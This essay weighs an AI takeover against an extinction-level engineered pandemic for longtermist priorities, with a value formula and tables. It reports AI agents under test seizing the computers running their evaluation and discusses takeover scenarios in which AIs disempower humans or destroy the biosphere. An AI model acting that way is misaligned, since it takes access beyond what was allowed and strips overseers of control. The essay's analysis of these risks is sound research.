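# AI takeover, engineered pandemics and the chance of a successor species: should the difference change longtermist priorities?

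## What would a pandemic and an AI takeover each leave behind?

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in choosing what to work on. A longtermist might choose a job tracking dangerous pathogens over one treating a common illness, because an outbreak that ended humanity would also prevent all later generations from existing. Much of longtermists' attention goes to pandemics from germs that people have altered and to AI systems that escape human control, either of which could, at worst, kill everyone.

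A virus that killed only humans would leave the apes, the crows and the forests, and some animal's descendants might one day build a civilization. An AI that had taken over the planet would still be there and would probably prevent this. Some longtermists conclude that a given chance of AI takeover is worse than the same chance of extinction by pandemic.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that such distant events matter because an astronomical number of people could exist in the future, and the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. They defend a strong version of longtermism, the view that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their impact on the long-run future. If they are right about timing, a civilisation that arises a hundred million years from now matters as much as one that exists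 next century.

### The terms

Human extinction means the death of every human being, whatever else survives, so a virus that killed every person but no chimpanzees would qualify. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh calls this "a very high bar" because a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all humans, across all the environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

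An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had, and it can happen without extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a pandemic whose survivors live permanently at subsistence level because advanced technology never returns. Greaves also points out that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe. If another species took our place and had the intelligence and capacity for well-being that make humans matter, the loss might be small from an impartial point of view.

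An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a pathogen that people have deliberately made or modified, such as a flu strain that escapes after a laboratory alters it to spread more easily. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley note that COVID-19 reached almost every community and that untreated rabies kills nearly all its victims. They see no strong reason why an engineered disease could not do both.

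In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over Earth's future, whether or not humans survive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses a slightly narrower definition that excludes cases where AIs acquire their power through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has said that even a US president trying to stop such systems would be like one person trying to hold back the US Army, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

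BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano considers the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". No takeover has happened, but AI agents that OpenAI was testing did seize the computers running their evaluation. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reports Christiano's view that the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not aim to take over fully and did not see humans as obstacles.

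A successor is whoever controls Earth's future after humans, whether a new species, an AI, or aliens who arrive later. Re-evolution means that, after humans are gone, another species able to build a technological civilisation evolves on Earth. It would happen, for example, if chimpanzees' descendants came to smelt metal and build radios. Foreclosure means making it permanently impossible for a later successor to arise or take control. An AI that covered the continents with power plants and factories would foreclose re-evolution, because chimpanzees and their descendants would have nowhere to live.

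### Four outcomes

For this purpose, a pandemic differs from a takeover in who holds power afterwards, not in the weapon used. Redwood Research mentions a pandemic as one way a rogue AI might cause mass deaths to its own advantage. If the AI ended up in charge, that would be a takeover.

| Outcome | In control after 1,000 years | In control after 100 million years |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, some humans survive | Humans, probably | Humans' descendants, or whatever has replaced them |
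| Pandemic, no humans survive | Nobody | Perhaps a new species, perhaps still nobody |
| AI takeover, no humans survive | The AI | The AI, or systems it has built |
| AI takeover, some humans survive | The AI, with humans under its rule | The AI, or systems it has built |

The most likely kind of pandemic is one that leaves survivors. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, participants' median estimates were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction, figures that Shulman and Thornley cite. Even a very high death rate can leave many people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that epidemics brought by European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, and the survivors' descendants live there today. A disease that killed 99% of people now would leave about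 80 million alive. With libraries to learn from, they would probably have rebuilt a good deal within a thousand years, though the permanent poverty in Greaves's example is also possible. No one knows what their descendants would be doing in a hundred million years. They might have settled other stars, or they might have recovered and then built an AI and lost control of it.

If the pandemic killed everyone, nobody would control Earth a thousand years later (assuming no AI system outlasted the people who ran it). A millennium is far too short for a new technological species to evolve, but a hundred million years may be long enough. Humans evolved from small mammals in the 66 million years since the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), a paper about searching for signs of alien technology, argues that Earth has a plausible chance of producing another technological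 species after humans, because intelligence, tool use, communication and social behaviour are all common among animals. It adds that the odds would depend strongly on how severe the extinction event was and on whether evolution favours technological intelligence at all.

That dependence on severity matters because some engineered germs would infect other species too. Biologists have warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports their view that these bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. A successor species would therefore have the best chance after a virus that infects only humans.

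After a takeover, the AI is in control at both dates. The thousand-year entry follows more or less from the definition of a takeover, but the entry for a hundred million years needs defending, since no human regime has lasted even a ten-thousandth of that time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives some reasons why power might become far more durable. New technologies have often upset old balances of power, and that will stop once all the major ones have been invented. Advanced AI would also predict events much better, so a ruler would be less likely to lose power by mistake. And if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely. These arguments make permanent control believable, but they concern machines that nobody has built and fall far short of showing that control would last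 for a hundred million years.

Redwood Research guesses that all humans would die in only about a quarter of AI takeovers. Survival would matter immensely to the people concerned, but the AI would be in charge either way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the survivors' condition as permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while living in material prosperity. Other life might not survive even if humans did, since an AI with a weak preference for keeping people alive might house them in a shelter and destroy the biosphere around it.

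### The argument

The comparison that matters is between a pandemic that kills every human and a takeover. Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, gave an early statement of the underlying thought, that a catastrophe's effect on other life matters too because it changes the chance that intelligent life re-evolves. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. After a pandemic that killed every human, another species might evolve and produce a new civilisation.
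2. An AI that had taken over would prevent this.
3. The new civilisation's future would have value.
4. So, at equal probability, an AI takeover loses more than a pandemic that kills everyone.

Whether another species could take humanity's place, and whether a ruling AI would prevent this, are factual questions, although nobody can test them by experiment. An AI could prevent it without being hostile to clever animals, since it might destroy their habitat by building things. Or it might leave the forests alone but stay in charge, in which case a newly intelligent species would, like any surviving humans, have no say over the future.

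The claim that the new civilisation's future would have value is mainly a moral one, though it also depends on a prediction about how the new species would behave. Two people could agree on that prediction and still disagree about whether such a future would be good. Someone who cares about humanity in particular, including its languages, music and family lines, may feel that a civilisation of intelligent apes replaces nothing that was lost. Someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering may not welcome a new civilisation at all. Greaves points out that moral disagreements of this kind already make it controversial whether human extinction would be enormously bad, even without considering a successor species.

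The numbered steps also leave out an assumption. A takeover loses more than a pandemic only if the AI's own future is worth less than what a new species could be expected to achieve, allowing for the chance that none ever appears. Many longtermists think this is likely, but it is not true by definition. Greaves observes that even an AI without feelings might create large numbers of beings with good lives, in which case its takeover need not count as an existential catastrophe. An AI might also claim regions of space that aliens would otherwise have reached, which further complicates the comparison.

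The possibility of a successor species also complicates how philosophers measure these losses. Greaves suggests defining the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct, immediately and painlessly. If another species would make something good of Earth in our absence, the value of humanity's future on this definition is smaller than it first appears, because part of what we would have achieved would happen anyway, in some form. An AI takeover that ruled out the successor and produced nothing good itself would then destroy more than the whole value of humanity's future, because it would eliminate both our future and the successor's.

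The conclusion is narrow because it applies only "at equal probability". It compares one percentage point of takeover risk with one percentage point of pandemic-extinction risk, and doesn't address which event is more likely or cheaper to prevent. It also excludes pandemics with survivors, which make up most of the danger from pandemics. After those, Earth would not pass to a new species, because humans would still be here.

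### Why it matters only to those who care about the far future

Shulman and Thornley give two separate reasons why a catastrophe would be bad. It could kill billions of people, and it could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. They argue that the deaths alone would justify much more government spending on prevention, even if future generations did not matter. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war), they calculate at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills five billion people or more. On these figures, the average American alive today has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

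In that calculation, a death from a virus counts as much as a death from an AI's actions. The calculation leaves out whatever evolves afterwards, which seems reasonable, because nobody now alive gains anything from a civilisation of apes a hundred million years from now. The argument about successors depends entirely on the value of the lost future, so a voter or health minister who thinks mainly about the living can set it aside without being mistaken.

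Such a person might even reverse the ranking, because a pandemic that causes human extinction kills everyone. Redwood Research guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average across the ways it might go.

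## Who has argued from this difference, and for what conclusion?

Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, made an early version of the comparison that did not involve AI or pandemics, asking whether human extinction might be good for the rest of life on Earth. The sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable, and all life from Earth will die out unless an intelligent species has carried some of it to another star system by then. Only humans seem capable of that at present. But humans are also driving many other species extinct, and some people are so disgusted by this that they think we deserve to go extinct too. If we did, perhaps a better species would evolve and save the rest of life.

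Tonn, a political scientist, dealt with this suggestion by comparing three probabilities. Humans might survive and settle another star system. If humans died out, a new intelligent species might evolve. And that species might then survive and settle another star system itself. Human extinction would be good for life on Earth only if:

*chance that a new species evolves × chance that it then succeeds > chance that humans succeed*

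Suppose humans have a 30% chance of success and a new species has a 50% chance of evolving. The new species would then need more than a 60% chance of success, twice ours, for replacement to offer better odds. Tonn saw no reason to expect this, since a new species could as easily be worse than humans as better. If both species had the same chance of success, the comparison would always favour humans, because a replacement might not evolve. He concluded that humans should try to survive for the sake of other life as well as their own.

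Tonn also doubted that intelligence would come back in time. He cited the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought its evolution on Earth had been a rather unlikely accident. Tonn asked whether it could evolve again from bacteria before the planet became uninhabitable, and answered "very possibly not". He was imagining a catastrophe that killed most animals along with us. Bacteria are a pessimistic starting point for a virus that killed only humans, because chimpanzees would survive.

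Tonn's inequality can also be used to compare catastrophes, although he did not use it that way. If humans and a successor species would each have a 30% chance of reaching another star, and a successor has a 50% chance of evolving, life on Earth still has a 15% chance of reaching another star after humans go extinct. If a catastrophe also ruled out any successor, the chance would be zero. But this calculation counts every species that escapes as an equal success, so whether that species is kind or cruel doesn't affect the result.

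### Would the replacement be any good?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) accepts that a new intelligent species might take humanity's place in the billion or so years before the sun overheats the Earth, but he calls this "very far from certain to happen". He thinks it would be less likely if the great apes died out too, as he expects they would in many of the ways humanity could end. Even if such a species did evolve, it might lack the qualities that make humanity's future worth having.

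For these reasons Bostrom counts every premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe, though he allows that some might be "relatively benign" according to some theories of value. This fits awkwardly with his definition of "humanity" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, not just *Homo sapiens*. If the descendants of chimpanzees built rockets, they would count as humanity, and our extinction would look more like a long interruption than an end. The length of the interruption can't be the problem either, since elsewhere in the paper he calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the billions of years that a civilisation could spend settling space. His classification therefore rests on his doubt about whether a successor would appear and what it would value.

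Bostrom advises maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe of any kind. Under this rule, a pandemic that killed everyone and an AI takeover that wasted the future would both count as failures, so there is no reason to prefer preventing one over the other if the two are equally likely. Anyone who argues from the chance of a successor species has to give up this all-or-nothing treatment and estimate how much value each catastrophe would leave behind.

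Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential faces the same difficulty. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* recommends keeping that definition and accepting that how bad such a catastrophe is depends partly on what other beings, alive now or later, do with our part of the universe.

### Leaving a message

If another species might follow us, we could try to help it. Christiano (2018), in *Sending a message to the future*, proposed leaving carefully chosen messages for whatever civilisation came next. He roughly estimated that spending about $10 million on this could make extinction from causes other than AI about 1/300 less bad. If such an extinction had a 3% chance of happening, that would be worth as much as lowering the chance by 0.01 percentage points.

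The estimate leaves out extinction caused by AI, presumably because no later species would then be free to follow the advice. Christiano therefore relied on the same difference between catastrophes as the argument about AI and pandemics, but he used it to support a different project, improving a successor's prospects. That project is worth doing only if a successor has a reasonable chance of appearing.

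Christiano explained the idea in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). The message might include lessons from history, social science that helps people live in peace, and a warning about AI, but no engineering hints that would speed up weapons development. He guessed that humans could have discovered such a message at least a century ago, before they had begun to think about many of the dangers it would describe.

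It would be hard to get the message to its readers. Anything on the Earth's surface soon ends up deep underground, and another species would not share our languages and might not share many of our concepts. Christiano suggested starting with a quick check of whether any landmark could last long enough to show where to dig. If one could, a few months of research would show whether the rest of the project was worth funding. He acknowledged that all this was speculative, and said that anyone who could find a way to reduce the risk from AI would probably do more good by working on that.

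Christiano also found it hard to say how much we should care about "the lizard people", meaning a civilisation that might evolve from some very different animal, or about an AI that used the universe in a way humans would never have chosen. He guessed that a future with such an AI would be about halfway in value between an empty universe and the best possible one, so he would treat it as half as bad as extinction.

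This guess weakens the case for ranking a takeover above a pandemic. If an AI's future would be half as good as the human future we lost, then a pandemic that killed everyone would be twice as bad as a takeover if no successor species followed. The takeover would be worse only if the chance of a successor after the pandemic were worth more than half of the lost human future. Someone could share Christiano's enthusiasm for helping a successor and still think extinction by pandemic is the greater loss.

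### From pandemics to AI

Harling used the possibility of a successor to compare pandemics directly with AI. The idea came from a conversation with Ord, who was visiting an effective altruism group at Warwick. (Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many longtermists belong to the movement.) Harling had not seen the argument before and was not sure whether it was new.

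Harling argued that people ask how likely an event is to kill all humans, or to leave humanity permanently unable to recover, when they should ask how likely it is to prevent any life from Earth from having a great future. Harling compared a pathogen that infects only humans with an asteroid that kills every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. Either might end humanity, but the great apes would survive the pathogen. In the original example each disaster killed 99% of people, which Harling later conceded was probably not enough to cause extinction, but the comparison still works for disasters that kill everyone.

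Harling suggested calling an event a "human existential threat" if it stops humanity from reaching a great future, and a "total existential threat" if it stops all intelligent life that originates on Earth from reaching one. Harling noted that the second kind might not be total, because intelligent life may originate on other planets too. An AI might threaten that life, while climate change on Earth could not, so "earth existential threat" might be a better name for an event that ends only the prospects of life from Earth.

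Harling distinguished AI from pandemics by assuming that an AI that caused human extinction would do the same to any equally intelligent species that evolved later. After adjusting rough estimates of each risk accordingly, Harling tentatively suggested that effective altruists might invest more in AI research "at the expense of biorisk", meaning work on dangerous pathogens. Harling offered the numbers only as an illustration, and thought they might not change which risks people worried about most.

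The same reasoning led Harling to give more weight to nuclear war and climate change, because either could harm much more of the living world than a human disease would. Someone persuaded by this might move money from pandemic prevention to nuclear disarmament rather than to AI. But the reasoning applies only to wars and warming severe enough to kill every human, which are a small part of what people fear from either.

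A reader objected that Harling seemed to assume a new species would do as much good as humans would. Harling replied that the cause of our extinction was unlikely to affect the new species' chance of sharing our values in any way we could work out, so this chance should not affect how we compare the risks. That is a fair answer when comparing a pandemic with an asteroid, since a new species might follow either, but not when comparing a pandemic with an AI takeover, since only the pandemic leaves room for a successor. If that successor's future would be worth very little, the pandemic and the takeover are almost equally bad.

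Harling also sketched, but did not build, a model of a race between two clocks. One counts down the time Earth will remain habitable, and the other counts down the time until its inhabitants are safe from extinction. A disaster adds time to the second clock. A lesser catastrophe might add a little and human extinction a great deal, because a new species would have to evolve, while some events would end any chance of reaching safety. In this model, human extinction is an enormous setback, but of the same kind as a lesser disaster.

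Ord, whose conversation with Harling started this discussion, told Big Think that re-evolution is a kind of safety net but "a much smaller chance than people imagine". The article's writer went on to call it "the overwhelmingly safe bet" that intelligence would evolve again, though neither gave a probability.

### Does extinction still matter most?

Some longtermists now doubt that extinction should be their main concern. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) recalls that a decade earlier, people who cared about the very distant future mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. Now they seem to her more worried about outcomes that most people would survive, such as a few people using AI to gain extreme power. This puzzles her because extinction still seems to her the clearest example of an event with permanent effects.

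Hutchinson asked around and collected several explanations, none of which involved a successor species. Making AI systems do what people want had turned out to be more promising than some had expected. AI was advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to make plans to control it, but perhaps too quickly for governments to stop them. The US government also seemed less willing to restrain AI companies than she might have hoped. She suspected that some of the change was just fashion.

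MacAskill, who had defended strong longtermism with Greaves and Thornley, brought one up in his reply the next day. He argued that AI safety is not really about extinction. He thought our species would survive in most cases where AI took power from humans, and he later put the chance of its lasting beyond 2100 at perhaps 80% or more. In nearly all of those cases, he thought, the AI would settle space. He added that if a biological catastrophe killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth was still habitable.

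He therefore saw a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 would prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, but he thought it more than 50% likely that some event by then would meaningfully affect the long-term value of the civilisation that Earth produces. He would lower the second figure somewhat if it covered only events whose effects we could predict, but not by enough to change his view.

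MacAskill counts an AI that settles space as Earth-originating life, so his figure of less than 1% is not an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. A takeover would normally change the future's value rather than leave space empty. He thinks there will almost certainly be a future to guide, and that AI safety is about who guides it.

MacAskill did not give the risk of an extinction-level pandemic, so it is unclear how much the low figure depends on re-evolution. If a pandemic had a 3% chance of killing everyone by 2100, the chance of a successor evolving would have to be at least two-thirds to bring the chance of permanent failure down to 1%. If the pandemic risk were only 0.5%, the figure could stay below 1% even if no successor ever evolved. A reader asked whether MacAskill had allowed for mirror life, which might kill the potential successors too. MacAskill answered other questions in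 the discussion but not that one.

The two percentages are also not enough to decide what longtermists should work on. A 1% chance of losing everything is as bad, on average, as a 50% chance of losing 2% of the future's value. The events that MacAskill considers more than 50% likely could also be improvements. His conclusion holds only if some of the possible changes are large and people can influence them, and he didn't try to establish either point in his short reply.

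In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that we could not be confident another species would replace us. By May 2026 he thought one probably would. He did not mention the change or give a reason for it, and it may be smaller than it looks, since someone who thinks re-evolution is 60% likely could say both things. Even so, the earlier statement gives us a reason to guard against extinction, while the later one gives us a reason to worry about it less.

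### Three conclusions

The possibility of a successor species might lead longtermists to give pandemics less weight, to give AI more, or to stop treating extinction as their central concern. Someone could accept one of these conclusions without the others.

The most direct argument is for giving pandemics less weight, since a successor species might make up for part of the loss. But this makes extinction-level pandemics less important relative to everything else that affects the distant future, not just AI, so a longtermist who accepted it might spend the money on preventing a permanent dictatorship instead.

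An AI takeover does not become worse just because a pandemic looks less bad, so giving AI more weight requires a further argument. With a fixed budget, work on AI might get some of the money taken from work on pandemics. But a takeover matters more in its own right only if we also count the loss of the species that might have replaced us if we had later died out for some other reason. How much this adds depends on how likely humans are to die out later and how good the successor's future would be.

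Another of Harling's readers suggested a different reason to worry more about AI. If intelligence evolves easily, it may also be easy to build, so dangerous AI could arrive sooner. This clue was more useful in 2020 than it is now, because today's AI systems are more direct evidence of how hard intelligence is to build.

MacAskill concludes that extinction should no longer be the central concern, but this does not especially favour work on AI takeover either. A human dictator who used AI to stay in power forever could also determine the whole future, and MacAskill thinks effective altruists have put too little effort into preventing this compared with AI safety. Hutchinson had become somewhat more willing to prioritise such risks, but she was still unsure how they compared with extinction, and worried that she was partly following the crowd.

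The difference between the two catastrophes can even support putting pandemics first. Matthew Rendall, replying to Hutchinson, considered the view that most wild animals suffer so much that it would be better if they did not exist. On that view, a pandemic that killed only humans would be worse than an AI that destroyed all sentient life, because the animals' suffering would continue and the one species that might have done something about it would be gone. Rendall was far from confident that wild animals' lives are that bad.

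## How much does the difference change the ranking?

Harling and MacAskill both relied on the chance of a successor species, but neither worked out how much worse it makes an AI takeover than a pandemic. Simple arithmetic gives a rough answer. The formula below is an illustration rather than a published model, and the numbers in the examples are hypothetical.

### The formula

Let a good future guided by humans be worth 1, and an empty universe 0. Humanity has not secured the good future yet, because it still has to get through the arrival of very capable AI. Call the chance that it does so without a takeover Q, and the value of a future controlled by the AI u. Humanity's prospects today, V, are the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is:

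*V = Q + (1 − Q)u*

If Q is 80% and the AI's future would be worthless, V is 0.8.

A pandemic that kills everyone destroys V, but a successor might make up for some of the loss. Let r be the chance that another technological species evolves while Earth is still habitable, and let k be the expected value of that species' future as a fraction of V. On average the successor restores a share rk of what humanity would have had, so:

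*loss from the pandemic = V(1 − rk)*

The value of k has to allow for everything that could go wrong for the new species, including the chance that it builds its own AI and loses control of it.

A takeover replaces a good human future, worth 1, with an AI's future, worth u:

*loss from the takeover = 1 − u*

The loss from a pandemic is measured from V and the loss from AI takeover from 1 because the pandemic would come before the AI transition. If a patient catches pneumonia a week before a dangerous heart operation, curing it saves someone who may still die in surgery, whereas preventing a death during the operation saves someone who is past the greatest danger. Preventing a pandemic is like curing the pneumonia, because humanity still has to face the AI transition afterwards.

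The formula assumes that the pandemic comes before that transition, that nobody survives it, and that no AI keeps running once the people are gone. If one did, it might take control of Earth, and the outcome would be something like a takeover. The formula also treats every future without a takeover as equally good, which ignores human dictators, and it leaves out whatever aliens might do with our region of space. Strictly, a takeover can happen only if humanity lasts long enough to build the AI, but this hardly changes the result when the risk from pandemics is a few per cent.

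### A worked example

Suppose Q is 0.8, r is 0.8, k is 0.75 and u is 0. Then V is 0.8, and the successor restores 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of what the pandemic destroys. The pandemic causes a loss of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the takeover causes a loss of 1, about 3.1 times as much.

Part of that gap doesn't depend on successors. If no species could replace us, the pandemic would lose 0.8 and the takeover would still be 1.25 times as bad, because even without the pandemic humanity had a 20% chance of losing its future to an AI. The possibility of a successor then multiplies the ratio by 2.5.

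The result depends heavily on u, which is 0.5 under Christiano's guess about an AI's future. With everything else unchanged, V rises to 0.9, and the loss is 0.36 from the pandemic and 0.5 from the takeover. The takeover is still worse, but only by a factor of 1.4. Without a successor, the loss from the pandemic is 0.9, which makes it much worse than the takeover. For someone who shares Christiano's guess, then, which catastrophe is worse depends on whether there is a successor. With k at 0.75, the takeover is worse only if the chance of re-evolution is above about 59%.

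The table changes one or two inputs at a time. A ratio above 1 means that the takeover is worse.

| Change from the first example | Pandemic loses | Takeover loses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Q = 0.8, r = 0.8, k = 0.75, u = 0) | 0.32 | 1 | 3.1 |
| No re-evolution (r = 0) | 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Re-evolution unlikely (r = 0.3) | 0.62 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Successor's future worth little (k = 0.1) | 0.74 | 1 | 1.4 |
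| Successor's future worth as much as ours (k = 1) | 0.16 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Even odds of a takeover (Q = 0.5) | 0.20 | 1 | 5.0 |
| AI's future half as good (u = 0.5) | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| AI's future half as good, no re-evolution | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| AI's future worse than nothing (u = −0.5) | 0.28 | 1.50 | 5.4 |

The successor matters a great deal only when r and k are both high. If either is low, the ratio stays close to 1.25, its value with no successor. The row with even odds of a takeover is less intuitive. On this arithmetic, someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely should consider a pandemic that kills everyone a smaller loss, because the expected value of the future was already lower.

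The chance of a successor also raises how good an AI's future would have to be for the pandemic to be the worse event. This threshold rises from about 0.17 without re-evolution to about 0.63 with r at 0.8 and k at 0.75. Longtermists who think the AI would produce nothing of value would rank the takeover as worse in either case, and the chance of a successor widens the gap.

### Earlier attempts at the sum

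Harling supposed that in the next century the pathogen has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity and the asteroid 0.01%. Because the asteroid would also kill every large land animal, Harling supposed that intelligent life would fail to return in 95% of cases after the asteroid and 70% after the pathogen. The pathogen then has a 0.7% chance of ending intelligent life on Earth for good, and the asteroid 0.0095%. This makes the pathogen about 70 times as likely as the asteroid to end intelligent life for good, compared with 100 times as likely to wipe out humanity.

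Harling initially misplaced a decimal point, which shrank the gap to 7, and a reader caught the mistake. With the correct numbers, the effect on other species makes little difference. The pathogen leaves a 30% chance of re-evolution, and even if the new species' future were worth as much as ours, the formula above would make a takeover only 1.8 times as bad as the pandemic.

Another of Harling's readers built a rough model of how much successors should reduce our estimate of existential risk as a whole. The reader started from Ord's figure of about 16% for the next hundred years, and assumed that after each catastrophe a new species would reach the same dangerous stage every 500 million years or so, and that most of the future's value lies more than about a billion years away. The estimate fell to between 9.8% and 12%. The reader had spent only a couple of minutes on the model and warned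 against taking it seriously.

In the model, none of Ord's catastrophes stops new species from evolving, which is one of the flaws the reader listed. But AI accounts for about 10 of the 16 percentage points, and an AI that had taken over probably would stop them. If we apply the same reduction only to the other 6 points, the total falls to roughly 14%. Most of the original reduction came from assuming that a new species could replace us after an AI takeover.

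*Not all x-risk is the same* suggests a different method, based on how long life on Earth would take to become as intelligent as humans are now and how much value it would then create per unit of time. The formula above doesn't account for this delay, which would be a serious omission if the new species could never leave Earth, because waiting 100 million years would use up perhaps a tenth of the time before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable. The delay would matter much less for a species that settled other stars and survived for many billions of years.

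### Did Ord already count the successor?

Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, not extinction. Harling admitted confusing the two after a reader pointed this out. If Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics already allows for the chance of recovery, reducing it again for the same reason would count recovery twice.

Ord's figure certainly accounts for recovery by human survivors. He would not have counted a pandemic that killed most people but after which the survivors rebuilt, because it would not have destroyed humanity's potential.

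Ord's estimate of existential risk probably hasn't already been reduced to allow for recovery by another species. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* reads Ord's definition as covering the good that humanity "or its descendants" could bring about, which would exclude a civilisation of intelligent crows. Bostrom's broader definition of humanity would include the crows, so an estimate based on it would already allow for their recovery and should not be reduced again. The choice of definition makes little difference to Ord's estimate, because Ord thinks re-evolution is much less likely than people imagine, and any deduction for it must have been small.

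A bigger difficulty is that Ord's 1 in 30 also includes pandemics whose survivors never rebuild. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes Ord's view that most of the existential risk from natural pandemics comes from a permanent collapse of civilisation rather than from extinction. If the same is true of engineered pandemics, a successor species would matter in only a minority of the cases his figure covers. Suppose a third of them were extinctions, losing 0.32 each as in the first example, and the rest were permanent collapses, losing the full 0.8. The average loss would be 0.64, and a takeover would be 1.6 times as bad as the average pandemic catastrophe, rather than 3.1 times.

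### How likely is a pandemic that kills everyone?

Ord's 1 in 30, published in 2020, is one of the higher estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on such questions for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, while the median expert on biological risks put it at 1%. Over the course of the tournament's discussions, the superforecasters' estimate fell to about a tenth of its starting value, while the experts' rose slightly. Only seven of those experts completed the final survey, so their median could easily have been different with another seven.

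80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide for people choosing careers, calls the tournament's figures perhaps the best available but lists several reasons for caution. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over decades. Some participants gave answers many orders of magnitude higher than others. The experts already worked on catastrophic risks, so they may have been more worried than colleagues who didn't.

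Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is far too high. He finds that Ord's case consists mostly of facts that sceptics also accept, such as laboratory leaks and the Soviet bioweapons programme. That programme employed 9,000 scientists, but Thorstad quotes a leading expert who judged that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also says the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of a disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on remote Christmas Island.

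The small number of survivors humanity might need to start again also supports the sceptics. Seven thousand might be enough, and a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of eight billion people to leave so few. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered extinction caused mainly by an engineered disease extremely unlikely, though they did not rule it out. ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that anyone can give a robust probability, and suggests that the most plausible route to extinction may involve one or more pathogens combined with other factors.

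Thorstad makes a good case that Ord did not justify the number, but we can't infer the right number from that. A reader replied that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and no one could have evidence of that yet. For example, scientists warned about mirror bacteria a year after Thorstad's essay, and 80,000 Hours thinks it might become possible to make them within a decade.

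Other recent forecasts concern much smaller outbreaks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities to help people make viruses. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing a trial of how much AI helped people with laboratory work. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from extinction, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of extinction risk than of its size.

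### How likely is an AI takeover?

Ord's estimate for AI in 2020 was 10%. The 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But an AI could take over without killing everyone. If Redwood Research is right that everyone would die in only about a quarter of takeovers, a 3% chance of extinction suggests about a 12% chance of takeover.

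For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030. It was 10% if AI progressed fast enough to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and in that scenario the median for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 15%. Because these forecasts are about deaths rather than who ends up in control, they exclude a takeover that left everyone alive but might include a virus that a terrorist made with an AI's help.

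In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, an outcome much closer to a takeover, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these figures as statements of his beliefs, not the output of a model.

In the 2026 lectures that Wiblin published, Christiano said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect them to take the fastest path, but he still thought it would be exceptionally high under realistic policies. He also said that there are no similar past events from which to calculate a probability, and that other people might say 10% or 90%. Nobody can check such a judgement against a track record, as they could a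 weather forecaster's.

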